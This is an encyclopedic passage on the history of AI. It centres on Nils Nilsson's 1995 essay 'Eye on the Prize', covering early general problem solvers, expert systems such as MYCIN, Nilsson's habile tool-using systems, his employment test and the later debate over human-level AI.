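# Nils Nilsson's 1995 essay "Eye on the Prize" and the return to human-level AI

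## From general problem solvers to expert systems, 1956 to 1994

*Eye on the Prize* (1995) is an essay by Nils Nilsson (1933–2019), an American computer scientist at Stanford University. It appeared in *AI Magazine*, published by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Nilsson argued that artificial intelligence had shifted from its original goal of programs with people's general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs", each highly competent in one narrow area. He also argued that a return to the original goal was beginning. The "prize" is human-level AI, meaning machines that can do most of the things people use intelligence to do. Nilsson bases his argument on the field's first forty years and assumes readers know that history.

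### The founders' goal and the General Problem Solver

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues outlined a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" once someone had described it precisely enough. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and they thought a single summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. They saw the main obstacle as people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' speed or memory.

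Herbert Simon went further in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell. He said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had taken on (the passage is reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The printed version also predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, a forecast highlighted in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a course reading list. This was far too optimistic. In August 1978, the chess player David Levy still beat the reigning computer champion by three wins to one, with one draw, as Nilsson recounts in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

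Simon and Newell did have working programs to point to. With J. C. Shaw they presented the General Problem Solver (GPS) at a conference in Paris in 1959, and they took it to be a theory of how people solve problems as well as a program that solved them. Its method, means-ends analysis, works by reducing differences. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operator, an action known to reduce that kind of difference. If the operator's conditions do not yet hold, making them hold becomes a subproblem, and the program runs a new copy of itself on it. Nilsson illustrates this with a child, Sammy, who is at home and should be at school:

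1. The difference is one of place, and the operator that reduces it is driving Sammy to school.
2. Driving requires a car that works, and the battery is dead. GPS sets up "have a working battery" as a new goal and starts a second copy of itself.
3. The second copy finds an operator for its own difference: call a mechanic, who will install a battery. Calling requires a phone number. The number is at hand, so the operator applies.
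4. The second copy has finished. The first resumes, finds that driving is now possible, and Sammy gets to school.

Its designers called the procedure general because nothing in it concerns cars or schools. The knowledge specific to each new kind of problem was in a table that a person had to write, listing the differences that might arise and matching them with operators. GPS solved a number of logic problems and puzzles, but it did not last long as a program or as a theory of human thought.

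Other early programs did well on tasks that people regard as tests of intelligence. James Slagle's SAINT solved 52 of 54 calculus problems from first-year final examinations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Thomas Evans estimated that his program could solve between 15 and 20 of the 30 geometric analogy questions on a typical college admission test, a score that compared well with the average high school student's. But the programs were developed separately and each represented problems in its own way, so SAINT could not solve analogy questions.

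### Why general methods stalled

Programs like these search a tree of possibilities. If every situation allows *b* moves and the goal is *d* moves away, an exhaustive search generates *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> situations. With three moves at each step and a goal ten steps away, the total is 88,572, which a computer of the 1960s could manage. With ten moves and twenty steps, which Nilsson calls only modestly difficult, the total exceeds 10<sup>20</sup>, and a machine generating a billion situations a second would need more than 3,000 years. Heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search away from unpromising moves, reduce *b*, but the total still grows exponentially with *d*. Cutting the moves from ten to four in the twenty-step problem still leaves over a trillion situations.

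Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and colleagues anticipated it in 1955, when they noted that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient and that the field needed a theory of the size of a calculation, but they had no remedy. In a critical 1973 report, the British mathematician James Lighthill named the explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments, and British researchers had trouble getting funds afterwards.

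The arithmetic describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out solving particular large problems. Richard Korf of the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-author reported in 1996 that they had found the shortest solutions to random instances of a sliding-tile puzzle with more than 10<sup>24</sup> positions, using a better estimate of how far a given position is from the goal. But such an estimate applies to only one kind of puzzle, so they avoided the explosion by using knowledge of the particular problem, which a general method was supposed to do without.

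Early programs also lacked everyday knowledge. In the early 1960s Bertram Raphael, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that could deduce answers from facts typed into it. Before it could work out how many fingers John has, someone had to enter the facts that John is a boy, that every boy is a person, that a person has two hands and that a hand has five fingers. People learn millions of such facts as they grow up, without concentrated effort, and use them to understand ordinary sentences, but nobody had a practical way to put them into a machine.

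### MYCIN and the narrowing of the field

Expert systems avoided both difficulties by giving up breadth. An expert system applies rules gathered from human specialists to problems in one field. In a small enough field, a team can write down most of the facts that matter, and the rules keep the search short.

The example that made the approach famous was MYCIN. Edward Shortliffe, a Stanford medical student, conceived it in the early 1970s with Bruce Buchanan and with Stanley Cohen, head of clinical pharmacology at the medical school. It was to advise physicians on bacterial infections and their treatment. The team interviewed specialists in infectious disease and turned what they said into IF–THEN rules, 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 36, in paraphrase, runs:

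> IF the organism is Gram-negative, AND it is rod-shaped, AND it is anaerobic, THEN conclude with certainty 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a standard laboratory stain, and anaerobic bacteria live without oxygen. The 0.6 is a "certainty factor", Shortliffe's measure of how strongly the experts believed the conclusion. Shortliffe did not regard it as a probability, because the experts did not necessarily think there was a 0.4 chance that the organism was something else.

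MYCIN chained its rules backward. To determine whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, it tried rule 36 and checked each of the rule's three conditions by looking for other rules whose THEN part would settle it. It did the same for the conditions of those rules, and so on until it reached facts that no rule could supply, which it got from the physician or a database. The chain also let the program explain its reasoning. A physician who asked why the organism's shape mattered would be told that it helped determine whether the organism was *Bacteroides*.

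Shortliffe and colleagues tested MYCIN several times by asking physicians to compare its recommendations with their own. Seventy percent of its therapies were acceptable to a majority of the evaluators. The team noted that Stanford's own faculty generally reached less than 75 percent agreement under the same criteria, so MYCIN was not far from the specialists on the test cases.

Outside those cases it could fail badly. Nilsson repeats a story that John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, once described to MYCIN a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy. The program accepted this because nobody had thought its medical knowledge needed to include the fact that men cannot become pregnant. Researchers called such systems "brittle" because they failed, without any sign of it, on problems outside their field and on problems within it that depended on something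 the rules left out. The certainty factors agreed with probability theory only under restrictive assumptions, and as rule sets grew, the same evidence could count more than once.

MYCIN's designers had kept its rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applied them. This allowed William van Melle to remove the medical knowledge and produce EMYCIN, which others filled with rules for tax planning and for the analysis of mechanical structures. Like GPS, EMYCIN was still a general procedure for which people had to supply the knowledge. But the builders of expert systems put most of their effort into that knowledge, and none of it carried over from one field to the next.

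### Nilsson's own part

Nilsson took his doctorate at Stanford in 1958 and spent much of his career at SRI, a research institute in California. From 1966 he, Charles Rosen and Bertram Raphael led the building of Shakey, a mobile robot that modeled its surroundings, planned its actions and carried them out. That work produced two lasting methods, A* and STRIPS. A* finds a shortest path by always extending the partial path with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. STRIPS, a planner, describes each action by the conditions it needs and the facts it makes true or false, and chooses among actions by means-ends analysis, as GPS had.

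Nilsson moved to expert systems partly because of his sponsor, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the mid-1970s his group was using DARPA money to develop a "computer-based consultant" that would talk a person through repairing equipment. The group started with an air compressor and planned to move on to a jeep engine. After a visit in April 1975, Colonel David Russell, a DARPA program manager, reviewed the three-year, $2.2 million plan and wrote to his chief, "I can't see how it can be defended as a near-term application". Russell became head of the office later that year and ended the project.

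Nilsson then joined the PROSPECTOR project, which his SRI colleagues Peter Hart and Richard Duda had begun. PROSPECTOR was an expert system to help geologists find mineral deposits. It was modeled on MYCIN but handled uncertainty more carefully than MYCIN did. For each rule, the geologists gave one factor by which the odds of the conclusion rise if the premises are true, and another by which they fall if the premises are false. For example, if the odds of an ore deposit are 1 to 50 and a finding raises them by a factor of 10, they become 1 to 5.

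PROSPECTOR's best-known success was at Mount Tolman in Washington State, where a mining company had already found an ore body and drilled more than 200 holes. The program mapped the ground favorable for molybdenum, and later drilling matched the map, including a large area of ore that nobody had known about. Low prices kept anyone from mining the site. Nilsson had helped to build PROSPECTOR, though he later judged such programs insufficient.

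The doubts began before 1995. Nilsson was AAAI's president in 1982–83, when expert systems were becoming a business. In his presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001* (1983), he argued that a project to develop a "computer individual" with a continuing existence in time would stimulate research. Unlike a MYCIN consultation, which ended when the physician had an answer, this program would continue to exist from one task to the next.

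### Boom, winter and smaller goals

Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called XCON in 1980 to check that customers' computer orders were complete and that the parts fitted together. By 1989 XCON and related programs had about 17,500 rules, and the company estimated the net return at more than $40 million a year. At the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet, a system of about 800 rules reached the same conclusions as human analysts about 98.5 percent of the time. One survey listed over 130 expert systems in use in the mid- to late 1980s, for tasks including marketing grain and repairing disk drives.

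Expectations exceeded even these results. At AAAI's 1984 convention, Drew McDermott of Yale University spoke of "deep unease" among established researchers, who feared that sponsors' hopes were too high and would end in disaster. The downturn that followed in the later 1980s became known as the "AI winter". AI companies closed, large computer firms ended their research, and AAAI's membership shrank. Between 1987 and 1989, DARPA's budget for basic AI research and for Strategic Computing, its large program of military applications, fell from $47 million to $31 million. Jacob Schwartz, the mathematician who directed the responsible office in those years, had written that the field had achieved limited success in particular areas but had failed to reach the broader goals those successes hinted at. Nilsson's project was among those that were canceled during his tenure, while Carnegie Mellon University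 got more money for speech understanding and self-driving vehicles.

By Nilsson's account, the failure of overpromised products drove researchers further from the original question. They made fewer bold predictions, chose goals they could reach, and emphasized helping people rather than replacing them. Sponsors wanted better databases, user interfaces and networks, and AI researchers became content to add some intelligence to these larger systems where it was useful.

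*A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), which Grosz and Davis edited for AAAI, reflects the mood of the following years. (ARPA was DARPA's name at the time.) Industry by then used a few thousand expert systems. The report came out of an April 1994 meeting to help the agency set an agenda for foundational research, but the committee organized that agenda around four kinds of "high-impact" application that would serve national needs: simulated worlds for training, assistants for finding information, "project coaches" to track a design team's decisions, and teams of robots for dangerous or tedious work. The committee expected limited versions to be possible within five years and full versions in one or two decades.

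The committee still held that all four applications needed a common core that included common sense, perception, learning and communication in human terms, but these abilities now had to be justified by their use in the applications. Of the four, the training simulations came closest to the Dartmouth goal because they called for humanlike agents that could perceive, plan, learn and converse. In Grosz and Davis' example, such agents would let crisis managers rehearse for a hurricane without hiring thousands of actors to play victims and firefighters.

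## What the 1995 essay argued and predicted

Nilsson's essay came out on June 15, 1995, nine months after the committee's report, and reversed the committee's priorities. Nilsson made the general program the goal and treated specialized programs as its tools.

Nilsson argued that performance programs had displaced general ones. MYCIN and XCON were both performance programs. Other founders saw the same thing. A couple of years later Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, told an interviewer that the field had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", a remark that appears in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

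Disappointment and cautious sponsors explain part of the shift. Nilsson added another reason, the field's own success, in *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk he gave at least ten years after the essay. He compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. Some climbers gave up on the summit early and said it was nobler to help people along the way. Later the field's methods became so useful that more climbers left for "green valleys", his term for problems in biology, business and defense.

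### The recommendation and the forecast

In his 2010 history, Nilsson wrote that he had argued in the essay for more effort on generally intelligent systems "in addition to" work on smart tools, his later name for useful specialized programs. So he wanted to change the balance of effort without abandoning applications. His design even depended on good specialized programs, because the general program would work through them.

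Nilsson wrote that AI was "at the beginning of another transition", which he predicted would "reinvigorate efforts" to build programs of general, humanlike competence. This prediction is about what researchers would work on, so it could come true even if all their efforts failed. He also predicted that successful programs would use performance programs as tools, "much like humans do". The essay's abstract gives no date for human-level AI or for the end of the transition, and no measure of progress toward either. He first proposed such a measure, the employment test, in 2005.

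The forecast is in slight tension with the recommendation, because researchers who were already returning to the general goal would have needed less urging. Both can be true if the return had only just begun. In his 2010 summary, Nilsson kept the recommendation and the design but left out the forecast.

### How a habile system would work

Nilsson called the programs he wanted "habile", an old word for skillful. In 2010 he defined a habile system as one that can learn to use smart tools the way people do. He wrote in the 1995 essay that an intelligent program has to discover which tools and knowledge exist, choose those that suit its problem, and learn to use them (quoted in St. Amant and Wood, 2005, *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents*).

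An invented example shows what this would involve. A physician at a small clinic has a patient with a bacterial infection and asks a computer for help. An expert system like MYCIN would ask about the organism and recommend a drug, and its work would end there. If the clinic had run out of the drug, the program would have no rule that applied. A habile system would go about it differently:

1. It finds out what is available. The clinic's computers hold an expert system for infections, a database of the pharmacy's stock and a program that schedules deliveries.
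2. It matches these to the problem. The expert system can choose a drug, and the database can show whether the clinic has it.
3. It learns to use them. By reading the expert system's manual, or by trying it on old cases with known outcomes, it discovers which laboratory results the expert system needs and which infections it handles badly.
4. It runs the expert system, looks up the recommended drug in the database and finds none in stock. It then goes back to the expert system for a second choice, or uses the scheduling program to have the first choice delivered.

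The habile system in this example contains no rules about bacteria, and the same program could later help a geologist by learning to use PROSPECTOR. Under Nilsson's design, only the skill of finding and using expert systems would need to be general, so each expert system's knowledge could stay specific to its field.

The third step makes the system habile. Programs had called other programs for decades, but a programmer usually found the tool, decided when it applied and worked out how to call it. The General Problem Solver (GPS) had the same limitation, because a person had to write its table of operators. A habile system would have to write such a table itself and revise it whenever a new tool appeared.

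### The Internet Softbot

About two weeks before Nilsson's essay appeared, Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, described a working program that did part of this. Their group at the University of Washington had built the Internet Softbot, short for "software robot". It acted through commands such as mail and ftp, which copies files between computers, instead of through a robot's arms and wheels. Its equivalent of a camera was a set of commands that gather information, such as ls, which lists files, and netfind, which helps find a person's e-mail address.

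The user stated a goal, and the Softbot chose the commands and their order. One request was "Get all of Kambhampati's technical reports that aren't already stored locally." The ftp command could not handle "all" or "not already". The Softbot first ran commands to find the computer that held the reports. It then connected to that computer to list the reports, checked which ones the user already had, and planned the ftp commands for the rest. It had to alternate between planning and acting because it lacked the information to make the whole plan at the start.

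The Softbot also needed a way to decide when it had searched enough. The Internet was too large to search completely, so failing to find something usually proved little. Etzioni and Weld's example is a search for the cheapest direct flight. After querying SABRE, an airline reservation system, the Softbot could treat its list of flights between two cities as complete. If the user then asked for only United Airlines flights, it could answer from that list without querying SABRE again. If it was told of a new flight or an unspecified fare increase, it would stop treating the list as complete and gather more information. Part of using a tool well is keeping track, as the Softbot did, of what the tool's answers cover and when they go out of date.

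So the Softbot could match tools to problems, but it did not learn to use new ones. It relied on ready-made descriptions of each command and service, in a form its planner could use. These descriptions did the job of GPS's table. Together with background facts about people and machines and some search rules, they made up about 30 percent of the code, more than the planner. The Softbot could not use a new Internet service until it had a description of it. Etzioni and Weld called the program's ability to adapt "rudimentary", and the program rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed rebooting. Nilsson also had in mind performance programs, which contain expertise that their users lack. Many of the Softbot's tools were simpler, and some, such as the command for copying files, contained no expertise.

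Other programs of the time had different parts of the design. WebWatcher learned from people's reactions to its advice, but it only suggested which link to follow next on the World Wide Web. Etzioni and Weld predicted that within two years "information brokers" would choose among the existing search indexes by cost, coverage and speed, and discard the poorer results. Their own university was developing one. Like a habile system, such a broker picks the best specialized program for the job, but it handles only searches.

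The Softbot is therefore mixed evidence for the transition Nilsson predicted. It accepted many kinds of requests and handled them using tools built for other purposes, which is how he expected general programs to work. But assistants for finding information were also one of the four applications in Grosz and Davis' report, and a researcher could build one without any interest in human-level AI.

### Does using tools take general intelligence?

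Nilsson's definition requires a system to learn to use its tools, which answers a possible objection that tool use is too easy to count as general intelligence. Some wasps, which would not meet this requirement, pound down the earth of their nests with a pebble. St. Amant and Wood, who reviewed research on animals to guide work on tool-using machines, conclude from such cases that tool use is possible without any capacity for learning. They add that careful programming could build a range of such behaviors into a machine, and the Softbot supports this claim.

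Learning to use a tool is much harder, even for clever animals. In one series of experiments, capuchin monkeys had to get food out of a transparent tube too narrow for their hands. One monkey, given a bundle of reeds too thick to fit, correctly began by unwrapping the tape that held the reeds together, but then tried to push the tape through the tube. St. Amant and Wood compare this to an automated search with poor heuristics. In another experiment, chimpanzees had to push a piece of fruit clear of a barrier by poking the narrow end of a rod through a small hole. They all picked up the rod by the end that was easier to hold, and failed. They had the right tool and a good idea of its purpose, but had not worked out how their grip would affect what it could do.

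A refined version of the tube experiment tests whether an animal has learned why its method works. The tube has a hole in the bottom, and the food drops through if the animal pushes from the wrong side. The experimenters then turn the tube over, so that the hole is on top and no longer matters. An animal that still avoids the hole has probably learned an association rather than the reason behind it. The habile system in the clinic could make the same mistake. If it had learned from old cases that the expert system was reliable, it might keep relying on the expert system after the reason for that reliability had gone, for instance when a new strain of bacteria arrived.

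St. Amant and Wood propose a "tooling test" of intelligence with stages of increasing difficulty. The first stage involves simple tools whose workings are visible, such as a pole for reaching an object. The next involves making or improving tools, for example by slipping a pipe over a wrench handle for more leverage. A harder stage involves tools whose workings are partly or wholly hidden, as when someone picks a lock. Almost all software falls into this harder stage, since users see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. A program that learned to use other programs would therefore start near the difficult end of the scale.

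People get around this difficulty by reading the manual, but reading requires much of the intelligence that the design is supposed to provide. As Nilsson notes in his history, a program needs common-sense knowledge and background knowledge of the subject to understand ordinary text. It also needs common sense to check the results, so handing medicine over to an expert system does not remove the brittleness unless the program in charge has everyday knowledge. For example, a general program that passed MYCIN the facts about McCarthy's male amniocentesis patient would catch the error only if it had the knowledge that MYCIN lacked.

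This objection is strong, but much of the design survives it. The program in charge would need the knowledge of a sensible adult, but it could leave specialist knowledge of infectious disease to its tools, much as people rely on calculators and doctors. The tools would extend what the program could do, but the design assumes that the program already has common sense and can learn, and researchers in 1995 did not know how to build such a program.

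Ten years after the essay, St. Amant and Wood wrote that AI research had "not yet examined in depth" the intelligent use of tools. They said that researchers in robotics and user interfaces had only partly taken up Nilsson's challenge.

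## How Nilsson restated the goal and how others answered, 1996 to 2015

In the ten years after the essay, Nilsson proposed two tests of general competence, one for a single robot and one for the whole field.

### The office robot

In 1996 Nilsson contributed to a set of challenge problems for AAAI's national conference. He asked for a robot "factotum and errand-runner" for a typical office building, as Nilsson recalls in his 2010 history. These were the terms:

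- The building has no special equipment for robots.
- The robot must do any task that people could reasonably expect of it, given its sensors and its "effectors", such as arms and wheels.
- People may teach and train the robot, but nobody may program it once it has left the factory.
- It must stay on the job for a year without going back for reprogramming.

Because the tasks depend on the robot's body, a robot without arms does not fail for being unable to carry a box. Nilsson doubted that the builders could foresee every request and install a program for each. The office workers would know only what the robot could sense and do, so they would ask for things its programmers had never thought of. A fixed collection of performance programs would therefore fail, and the robot would have to plan and learn. The year on the job recalls the "computer individual" of his 1983 address, which was meant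 to continue from one task to the next.

By 2010 a Stanford team under Andrew Ng was working directly on the challenge with STAIR, the Stanford AI Robot, which could pick up things it had never seen. The team trained it on thousands of computer-generated pictures of staplers, mugs and other common objects, each labeled with the right place to grasp. The robot then picked up unfamiliar objects, including keys, screwdrivers and rolls of duct tape, 87.8 percent of the time. A success meant lifting the object about a foot and holding it for 30 seconds. Picking up objects is a small part of running errands, but it fits the terms of the challenge because nobody had programmed the robot for those particular objects.

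A robot either passes the office challenge or fails it, so the challenge cannot show how far the field has come.

### The employment test

Nilsson proposed a graded measure of progress in a 2005 essay, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, part of which appears in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To pass Nilsson's "employment test", programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The measure is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

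In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Nilsson (2008) gave a sample of 22 occupations from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs. The sample included computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, security guard, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

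Humans do the jobs in Nilsson's test collectively, and no one person could do them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *What is AGI?* (2013) concedes that this makes the test a little unfair, but argues that an unusually able person could learn nearly any of the jobs given enough time, and that a machine with general intelligence could learn them much faster. The post suggests giving machines the vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's license. That would make the test easier to run, but many of Nilsson's occupations, such as dishwasher, have no exam.

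Nilsson also specified that the test concerns which jobs machines can do, whether or not employers have automated them. One reason was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. This matters for reading employment statistics, because people may still hold jobs that a machine can do, and a job can disappear without any machine having learned it.

His wording leaves open how to count. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers: 600 retail salespeople, 300 home health aides, 60 proofreaders and 40 geographers. The score depends heavily on whether each occupation counts once or in proportion to its workers:

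| Jobs that machines can do | Score by occupation | Score by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader and geographer | 2 of 4, or 50% | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Retail salesperson only | 1 of 4, or 25% | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |

The machines that proofread and do geography are twice as advanced as the machines that sell when scored by occupation, but only one-sixth as advanced when scored by workers. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the interview with Nilsson in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, which Alexander Kruel published under the name XiXiDu. The reader added that the proportions shift as machines take over jobs. If the town's shops replaced all 600 salespeople with machines, the machines could do none of the 400 jobs that people still had. The score by workers would fall from 60 percent to zero, although the machines were as capable as before. Using a fixed list of jobs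 and worker numbers from a given year would prevent this.

### Educable systems

The employment test has a larger gap. An engineer could in principle pass it with 1,500 performance programs, one for each job, the kind of AI Nilsson had complained about in 1995. He addressed this in the same 2005 essay by arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote this passage in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Such a system would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

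The proposal partly fills a gap in the 1995 design, which assumed that the program in charge of the tools already had common sense. An educable system would acquire it gradually. Nilsson traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Marvin Minsky had explained in 1961 how the education might work. The program must be able to solve the first problem in reasonable time with what it starts with. It must then be able to solve the next with simple combinations of the methods it developed on the first, and so on up to very hard problems. The only alternatives Minsky saw were to give the program advanced resources at the outset or to imitate the vast exploration of evolution. Nilsson thought the field had been trying those alternatives and had obtained smart tools from them, but not human-level AI.

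For the starting abilities, he endorsed a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Machines had none of these in 2010, and Nilsson expected them to be very hard to achieve. Similarly, a chart in his 2008 slides, credited to his former SRI colleague Peter Hart, shows AI acquiring specialist skills before the general abilities of children. It plots AI's progress by human age, from a 40-year-old diagnostician in about 1970 to a 20-year-old "hot-rod driver" in 2005, with a ten-year-old child at some unknown later date.

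### How long it would take

Nilsson was cautious about dates. In the abstract of a talk in *AI Rising* (Nilsson, 1999), he asked whether the lessons of AI's first fifty years were enough to produce human-level AI in the next fifty, and left the answer for the talk.

*Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson's mountain-climbing talk, has an undated abstract. It mentions a Volkswagen that had driven itself 132 miles through desert, which Stanford's car did in a DARPA race in October 2005. It also says the climb began some fifty years earlier, which suggests a date of 2006, the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth study. Nilsson reported in the talk that most researchers still pursuing the summit thought it "might even take another fifty years or longer". He declined to predict a date in the 2010 book, saying only that success would probably come "sometime in this century".

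He was more precise in his interview with Kruel, which took place after October 2011, since Nilsson refers to an article from that month. Kruel asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Nilsson replaced "human-level" with a threshold on his employment test, the ability to do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median answers in the series, which covered 37 experts, were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Nilsson's dates were all later than the medians, but the comparison is loose because Kruel's usual question concerned science, mathematics and similar work, while Nilsson's threshold would also include many physical jobs.

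His estimates moved later, then earlier again. The date in the 1999 question was about 2050, the climbers' guess around 2006 pointed to the mid-2050s or later, and a few years after that he gave even odds for 2050. He also told Kruel that Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins were "on the right track" with their layered models of how the brain's cortex learns.

In a later interview in *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The 'AI Winter'* (Faggella, 2015), Nilsson recalled the old complaint that AI was not keeping its promises. Now, he said with a chuckle, people sometimes said that it was keeping them and was "too good". The interview contains no new estimate.

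### Whether human-level AI is the right goal

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued against pursuing human-level AI in 1995, the year of Nilsson's essay. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* attacked the Turing test, and some of its criticisms don't apply to the employment test. Hayes and Ford complained that the Turing test cannot measure partial progress, but Nilsson's fraction does. They also complained that the Turing test rewards fakery. One winner of an annual Turing-test competition had deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. The employment test doesn't require a machine to pretend to be a person, only to do jobs such as proofreading or washing dishes.

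Hayes and Ford's other arguments do bear on Nilsson's goal. The first compares AI to flight. Inventors who copied feathers and flapping wings made little progress. The Wright brothers succeeded by dividing the problem into parts, such as lift and control, and solving each by whatever means worked. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound but cannot land on a branch, and nobody considers them failures. AI programs likewise surpass people at some things and fall behind at others, so Hayes and Ford saw no reason to aim for the human combination of abilities. They also asked who would want a machine with that combination, since there is "no shortage of humans". They preferred machines that amplify human thought, as hydraulic power amplifies muscle.

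This led them to defend the expert systems that Nilsson found insufficient. Critics called such programs brittle, but Hayes and Ford pointed out that nobody criticizes other machines for doing only their intended task. They looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. Their defense is good against the charge of narrowness but weaker against errors within a program's intended field, like MYCIN's with the male amniocentesis patient.

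In his 2010 book, Nilsson agreed that machines already outperformed people at some tasks, but noted that nobody knew how to automate many other human skills. He gave two reasons why researchers would keep trying. AI systems could be cheaper than human workers, however many humans there were, and people trying to understand the brain would go on building computational models of what it does.

The economic reply addresses the argument from scarcity, because employers care about the cost of workers as well as their number. It doesn't show that employers would pay for general systems, since a restaurant that wants clean dishes can buy a dishwasher. Foresight Institute's blog post *AI* said that existing techniques could already produce the equivalent of a "dull but functional human", but only through a huge, coordinated project that would cost far more than one more dull human was worth. It suggested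 that cheaper hardware might change that by 2020. The case for generality therefore depends on whether one system can learn many jobs for less than it costs to build a separate system for each.

In 2012 Brian Hayes asked in American Scientist whether AI had "strayed from the true path" or found a better one. He compared Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s with Chinook, which became champion in 1994. Samuel's program learned from its wins and losses, and he wrote it partly to find out how learning works. Chinook relied on memory and speed. It searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and looked up the outcome of any position with eight or fewer pieces in a database of more than 443 billion positions. Google's translation program likewise used statistics from bilingual texts, without grammar rules or definitions, and it correctly translated a French proverb as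 "A scalded cat fears cold water."

Hayes found it hard to defend the complaint that such programs had solved the problem but missed the point, though he was tempted to make it. Brute-force methods had proved useful well beyond games, while imitating human thought had so far been less fruitful. He also noted that children learn language from exposure to it, which is closer to the statistical method than to following rules. But he thought the founders' questions remained. No one had explained why "shallow" methods succeeded, and he suggested that explaining it might lead researchers back to the deeper questions. His examples support Hayes and Ford's view of the value of specialized programs, but translation also gives some support to Nilsson's educable systems, because the program learned from examples instead of from a programmer's rules.

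### Who took the ideas up

Nilsson's accounts suggest that few researchers returned to the general goal in the decade after he predicted a return. In *Routes to the Summit*, he described the researchers who had not left for applied work as "re-focusing on their original goal", but in his 2008 slides he wrote that "little work" was under way toward human-level AI and asked why.

By 2010 he saw some movement toward general-purpose systems, at least in robotics. When he had proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, sponsors would ask exactly what the robot was going to do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. Now researchers were again building "decathlon robots", meant for many tasks instead of one. STAIR's web page contrasted the project with a 30-year trend of work on "fragmented AI subfields". DARPA was also paying for CALO, a software assistant meant to learn from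 its users, which SRI managed with more than thirty participating organizations. DARPA described the program behind it as its first broad effort in cognitive systems since the 1980s. Even so, CALO had a definite application, which was helping with military decisions.

Fewer researchers took up the idea of tool use. In *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents*, St. Amant and Wood borrowed Nilsson's word for their "habile agents" but applied it to physical tools. *Effective Tool Use in a Habile Agent* (2005), a master's thesis from North Carolina State University, describes one such agent, a Sony Aibo robot dog that picked up a stick and used it to reach objects otherwise out of range. Research on primates suggests that the brain keeps a map of the body and extends it to include a tool while the tool is in use. The robot's neural network maintained a similar map, which the robot used to work out how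 to stand and move to grasp the stick and reach with it. The experiment showed that a robot could treat a tool as part of its body when planning a movement. However, a stick is among the easiest tools to understand and is much simpler than the software in Nilsson's design.

Nilsson's 2005 goal got its clearest support from researchers in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term he took to mean roughly what he meant by human-level AI. Adams and eleven colleagues developed a roadmap for AGI from a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They thought human intelligence was too varied for any fine-grained measure, so they adopted Nilsson's educable system as their "pragmatic goal".

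The first requirement on the roadmap's list is that a system must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, though it may change its own structure as it learns. The office-robot challenge had the same condition. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, failed this requirement. Moving it to insurance or call-center work would have taken substantial reprogramming, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new kind of task. They based their map on theories of child development, and it ran from a newborn's abilities to an adult's. They placed seven test scenarios along it as milestones but did not lay out specific routes from one to the next.

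## General systems and tool use from 2012 to 2026

While Adams and colleagues were publishing their roadmap, other researchers were developing the methods behind today's general systems, and they began with narrow programs.

### From narrow networks to language models

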